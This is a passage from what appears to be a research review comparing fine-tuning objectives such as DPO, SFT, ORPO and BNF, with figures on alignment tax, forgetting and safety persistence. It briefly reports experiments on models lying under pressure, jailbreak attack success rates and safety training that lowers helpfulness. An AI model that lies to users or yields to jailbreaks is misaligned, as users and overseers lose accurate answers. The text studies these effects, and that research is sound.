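Epifano's results are little evidence about the effect of negatives because every model in the study learned by imitation. Deleting a harmful answer stops the model from imitating it but doesn't penalise it. Testing the negative would require keeping the bad answer as y− and pairing it with its correction. The nearest experiment that Epifano cites is by Xiao and Aranguri, who used preference pairs that favoured harmful answers. Swapping the labels, which turned those answers into negatives, worked better than deleting the pairs at the largest of three intervention sizes but not at the two smaller ones.

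The deception experiments included negatives, but these only trained the model to disregard the pressure, which SFT can teach with a single kind of target. *Resist, Update, Reject* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) set a task in which the model sometimes had to give way. The model first weighed evidence and reached an answer with confidence p. A source then contradicted it and stated a probability r that the source was right. The model should switch only if r is greater than p. If the source is right 75% of the time, the model should switch when its own confidence is 70%, but not when its confidence is 80%.

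Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made the right decision between switching and holding firm 64% of the time. DPO with an added SFT term raised this to 85%, and IPO raised it to 86%. SFT on the same preferred answers lowered it to 50%. Accuracy was almost as high (80%) when the training cases for switching and for holding firm came from different questions, so training didn't require examples of both decisions on the same question.

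SFT's failure is surprising because there were only two possible decisions, so an example of the right one also shows which one is wrong. One possible reason is that the model reported its decision in a fixed format, so the two answers in a pair shared most of their text. DPO and IPO would then have trained mainly on the decision, while SFT also trained on the shared text. Yang and Yeung kept the rest of the training recipe fixed, so SFT might have done better with settings tuned for it.

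The DPO model's judgement was still narrow. When an independent audit contradicted the source's claim about its own reliability, the model followed the audit in only 25% of cases, down from 46% before training.

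## Costs to general capability

In the deception experiments, DPO removed most of R1's lies but also lowered its MMLU score by almost six points. Researchers call such a loss an alignment tax. Training on good answers alone can also lower scores, so a drop after contrastive training doesn't show that the negative samples caused it.

### How a penalty reaches other skills

A bad answer consists mostly of words that good answers also need. DPO raises the probability of these words in the good answer and lowers it in the bad one, and the two effects often cancel only roughly. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) add in *As Simple as Fine-Tuning* that DPO reduces its weight on a pair too slowly when the two answers are nearly identical, as is common in mathematics. Suppose the preferred solution says that 3 + 5 = 8, the rejected one says 7, and the reference model gave both equal probability. Once training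 has made the correct sum 16 times as likely as the wrong one, DPO's weight on the pair (with β = 0.1) has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.43.

Penalising an answer the model would hardly ever give changes its parameters for little benefit. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) sorted the HH-RLHF pairs into five groups by how strongly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct already favoured one answer, giving extra weight to cases where it favoured the preferred one, and trained a separate copy on each group with DPO. The average score over five capability tests fell by 0.08 points for the copy trained on the smallest gaps and by 3.48 for the copy trained on the largest, which also learned the least about ranking new pairs. The group with the largest gaps included some pairs where the model had strongly favoured the rejected answer,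 so the result doesn't isolate the effect of unlikely negatives.

A model can also lose skills when training moves it too far from the original model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science or tool use and then tested it on unrelated tasks. The KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task, accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

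They also tested whether negatives affect forgetting. On science questions, they compared SFT on fixed correct answers with SimPO, which used the same answers plus wrong ones from another model. They also compared reinforcement learning with and without a penalty on wrong samples. Adding negatives had little effect on forgetting in either case, while training on-policy greatly reduced it. This is good evidence against the claim that negatives in general cause forgetting, but it covers only one task, one small model and one offline contrastive loss.

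Finally, a contrastive loss can reward differences in style, such as length. If y+ has 300 tokens and y− has 100, raising every token's log-probability by 0.01 in both answers widens the gap between their total log-probabilities by 2, although the model has learned nothing about which answer is better. When Kim and colleagues grouped pairs by difference in length, capability fell by 0.38 points in the group with the smallest differences and by 2.19 points in the group with the largest.

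In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) shows how uneven the damage can be. He trained Qwen3.5-4B on 549 pairs about company filings, using a length-normalised version of DPO with an SFT term on y+. In about 70% of the pairs, y+ was a long analysis and y− was a shortened copy without the numbers and dates. The other pairs contrasted a correct tool call with one that named the wrong tool. The table gives accuracy before and after training, averaged over eight seeds.

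| Task | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Extract three facts from a passage | 97.5 | 97.0 |
| Write a tool call | 98.8 | 95.2 |
| Sort a request into one of five categories | 93.8 | 63.6 |

The sorting task required a bare label, which is very different from a long analysis. Yuan suggests that this mismatch explains the large loss, though three tasks are too few to establish it. The model met its training objective mainly by making y− less likely, which accounted for at least 96% of the final margin. Yuan ran no version without the negatives, so this figure doesn't establish what damaged the sorting.

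### Six objectives on the same data

Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared six ways of fine-tuning a model while keeping the data, model and optimiser settings the same. Three were SFT, DPO and ORPO. A fourth, KL-regularised training, penalised movement away from the original model. The other two change the prompts:

- Conditional fine-tuning puts a marker such as "safe" or "unsafe" before each prompt, then uses the safe marker when the model is in use.
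- Inoculation prompting adds an explicit request for bad behaviour to half of the training prompts, so that the model associates such behaviour with being asked for it.

The training tasks were harmless and came from mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity. For DPO and ORPO, the rejected answers included unsafe ones. Vennemeyer and colleagues measured safety by wrapping harmful requests in five kinds of jailbreak prompt and counting how often the attacks succeeded.

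With 25,000 to 50,000 training tokens, the objectives differed in how well the model learned its task but little in safety. The model learned mathematics more slowly with ORPO than with the other objectives. At 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, attack success had risen fastest under SFT and DPO and was lowest under ORPO. At 800,000 tokens on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 73.5% accuracy with inoculation prompting and 60.0% with ORPO, while attacks succeeded 9.3% and 8.7% of the time, respectively.

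Averaged over all budgets, attacks on models trained on GSM8K succeeded 6.8% of the time with ORPO, 8.5% with SFT, 9.1% with DPO, 9.5% with conditional fine-tuning, 10.1% with inoculation prompting and 11.5% with KL regularisation. The last two did worse than SFT, although the paper recommends both as safer. On the other three datasets, attacks succeeded between 10.8% and 12.4% of the time with every method, with overlapping margins of error.

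Comparing ORPO with SFT comes closest to testing the effect of negatives, because ORPO adds a term to the SFT loss that compares y+ with y−. ORPO's better safety on GSM8K suggests that unsafe negatives can help a model keep its refusals while it learns something else. But the added term also raises the probability of y+, so the difference isn't due to y− alone. The researchers matched runs by total tokens, and if that count included rejected answers, the ORPO models also trained on fewer correct solutions. "Capability" in this study means skill at the task being trained, so the results can't show whether negatives damage unrelated skills.

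### A push that fades token by token

Mao and colleagues designed their Bidirectional Negative Feedback (BNF) loss to limit the damage from rejected answers. If a token in y− had probability p_ref before training and now has a lower probability p, a gradient step reduces its score in proportion to

p · (1 − p_ref) / p_ref

For a token that started at 60%, the push is 0.40 at first, 0.20 once the probability has halved, and 0.007 at 1%. Minimising log p would increase the push from 0.40 to 0.99. BNF also barely changes predictable words. If the model gives "House" a probability of 99% after "Opera", the initial push is only 0.01, compared with 0.99 under the unlikelihood penalty. BNF's push fades separately for each token, while NPO has one weight for the whole answer. Tokens in y+ get the usual SFT push at the start and as they become more likely. BNF needs no pairs and has no β to tune.

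Mao and colleagues compared BNF with six other losses on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using pairs of the model's own answers that a reward model had ranked. In the table, Wild-Bench and Arena-Hard are judge-scored tests of general helpfulness. The MATH score covers only the hardest problems in that benchmark, and CRUX tests reasoning about code.

| Method | Wild-Bench | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MATH | CRUX | MMLU |
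|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.2 | 33.9 | 78.5 | 6.8 | 38.1 | 62.4 |
| DPO | 39.5 | 60.4 | 70.5 | 8.5 | 31.8 | 56.4 |
| SimPO | 37.2 | 52.2 | 56.6 | 6.0 | 32.6 | 55.0 |
| SLiC | 33.2 | 49.1 | 66.6 | 8.3 | 33.9 | 61.4 |
| IPO | 36.1 | 50.1 | 79.9 | 9.2 | 39.2 | 59.8 |
| KTO | 34.7 | 45.4 | 78.8 | 10.0 | 38.9 | 63.7 |
| CPO | 34.1 | 44.6 | 79.2 | 9.3 | 38.7 | 63.5 |
| BNF | 37.5 | 54.8 | 77.0 | 9.3 | 35.4 | 61.4 |

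BNF kept most of DPO's gain in helpfulness and lost much less reasoning ability than DPO did. KTO and CPO scored at least as well as BNF on all four reasoning tests but gained less in helpfulness, so BNF is better described as a good compromise than as the method with the lowest alignment tax, which is how Mao and colleagues describe it. KTO and CPO both train on bad answers, so using negatives doesn't have to reduce reasoning ability.

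The results also depended on the model. BNF lowered Mistral 7B's GSM8K score by 3.0 points, while DPO lowered it by only 0.5. Neither method caused a loss on Gemma 2 9B.

### Protecting other skills

In DPO, β sets the strength of the KL penalty. Kim and colleagues varied β from 0.01 to 0.5 and found that with higher values, models generally kept more capability but learned less about preferences. In reinforcement learning, an explicit KL penalty may add little. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO with and without the penalty and found that the balance between new skills gained and old ones lost was about the same in most cases. The exception was Llama models learning to follow instructions. On-policy sampling seems to have prevented most of the loss of old skills.

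A likelihood term on y+ has a narrower effect because it protects only the preferred answers. In Yuan's experiment, the probability of y+ ended almost where it began, yet sorting accuracy fell by 30 points. It might have fallen further without the term. CPO and SLiC both include such a term, but on Llama, CPO preserved GSM8K performance while SLiC lost 12 points.

Replay mixes ordinary examples into the training data, so that an update which damages other skills also increases the loss. *InstructReplay* (2026) tested this while teaching models new facts. General scores fell by an average of 28.1 points with plain SFT, 7.5 with replayed answers from an existing dataset, and 3.1 with replayed answers sampled from the original model. The best version of replay, which trained the model to match the original's token probabilities, reduced the drop to 2.4 points.

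*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that a model's own samples can replace stored data, and that a KL penalty on those samples works slightly better than imitating them. Replay can even help with the new task. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), it made instruction data up to 1.87 times as efficient. These experiments used ordinary fine-tuning, so it is still uncertain how well replay offsets the capability loss from penalizing bad answers. The best sign that it can help comes from the deception experiments, where harmless examples restored the models' use of system prompts.

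Small adapters such as LoRA restrict how training can change the network. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that safety training made reasoning models safer but worse at reasoning. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that SFT on refusals through LoRA, even with the smallest possible adapters, gives similar safety to training the full model and keeps reasoning close to its original level. But a small adapter doesn't guarantee a small loss of capability, as in Yuan's case, where the adapter had only 0.034% as many parameters as the model.

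Early stopping limits all of these effects. In Yuan's runs, sorting accuracy was still 85% after 20 updates, dropped to 59% by about update 90, and ended at 64%. Stopping at 20 would have avoided most of the loss, but the margin was then only a ninth of its final size. The margin on held-out pairs kept rising along with the training margin, so a developer would have had to test unrelated skills during training to notice the loss.

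Training on less data also reduces the loss of general capability. Training Llama on all of HH-RLHF's harmlessness pairs lowered its general capability by 5.4 points. Kim and colleagues' method for selecting the safest 5% of pairs reduced this loss to 0.9 points, but a random 5% reduced it almost as much, to 1.1. Careful selection mainly helped the model learn more from the pairs it saw. The model's accuracy at ranking new pairs rose by 10.8 points with the selected pairs and by 7.0 with the random ones.

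### Safety training followed by helpfulness training

Developers often train a model for safety and then continue training it for something else. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested this order on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin without saying by how much. Qwen 2.5 7B initially guessed a dose and entered it in the record, but after DPO for safety it asked the user.

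Plaut trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters for safety, for helpfulness, or for one and then the other. He measured how much of the safety gain survived later helpfulness training:

(safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

The average was 84%. Helpfulness was far less durable, with only 4% to 11% surviving later safety training. One possible explanation is that Plaut's helpfulness training was too weak to undo anything. He considers this unlikely but hasn't ruled it out.

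The lasting safety came with reduced helpfulness. Across all the training runs, a straight line relating the two explained 77% of the variation. Training for both at once gave a result on the same line, even though some models that supplied the training data, such as GPT-5.1, were both safe and helpful. Every run used DPO, so it isn't clear whether SFT on those models' best attempts would have avoided the trade-off.

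### What standard benchmarks miss

Some studies find almost no cost. Li also ran three general tests on the Qwen 2.5 models trained on GSM8K problems. The trained models' averages differed by only 0.47 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 0.71 at 7 billion. At the smaller size, none fell more than 0.29 points below the original. But all three tests were multiple-choice, so a model could score well on them and still write worse answers. In *InstructReplay*, plain SFT at least halved the typical answer length on three written-answer tests.

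Scoring only one attempt at each question also misses a loss of diversity, as the Pass@k results on mathematics showed. MMLU and GSM8K can't detect context blindness or false refusals either.

Scoring can also exaggerate a loss. Midway through Yuan's training, accuracy at extracting facts appeared to fall to 62%. Most of the supposed errors were answers such as "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". Counting those as correct raised the figure to 99%.

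### A fair test of the negatives

A researcher could measure what y− adds by training two copies of a model on the same prompts and corrected targets, and giving only one copy the negatives. The comparison is cleanest with a loss that has a separate term for each answer, such as BNF, because removing the y− term doesn't change how strongly the loss raises the probability of y+. In DPO, that strength also depends on y−.

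Processing both answers takes roughly twice the compute of processing y+ alone, so a third copy should use the extra compute for more passes over y+. Each version also needs its own learning-rate search, with the same number of attempts. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models per method and compared the methods' best trade-offs. In alignment, that would mean comparing general capability between models that behave equally well.

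Measuring a loss of capability requires training runs with several seeds. Yuan's eight runs ended with sorting accuracies between 49% and 77%, so a single run could have suggested a loss as small as 17 points or as large as 45. Different seeds must also produce different runs. Li found that a software fault had made runs with different seeds identical. After the fault was fixed, the standard deviation between runs was as high as two points.

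A test may be too small to detect damage to a skill, so a statistically insignificant change doesn't show that the skill survived. Yuan decided in advance to call a skill preserved only if the 90% confidence interval for the change lay within five points of zero. Extracting facts met this criterion. Writing tool calls lost only 3.5 points on average but didn't meet it, because the interval calculated over questions reached −5.3.

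Besides the usual benchmarks, the tests should cover false refusals, honesty under pressure, adherence to system-prompt rules, diversity across repeated samples, and written answers in several formats. Repeating the comparison with on-policy negatives and with negatives from another model would show whether any loss of capability comes from penalising bad answers in general or from penalising answers the model would never have given.
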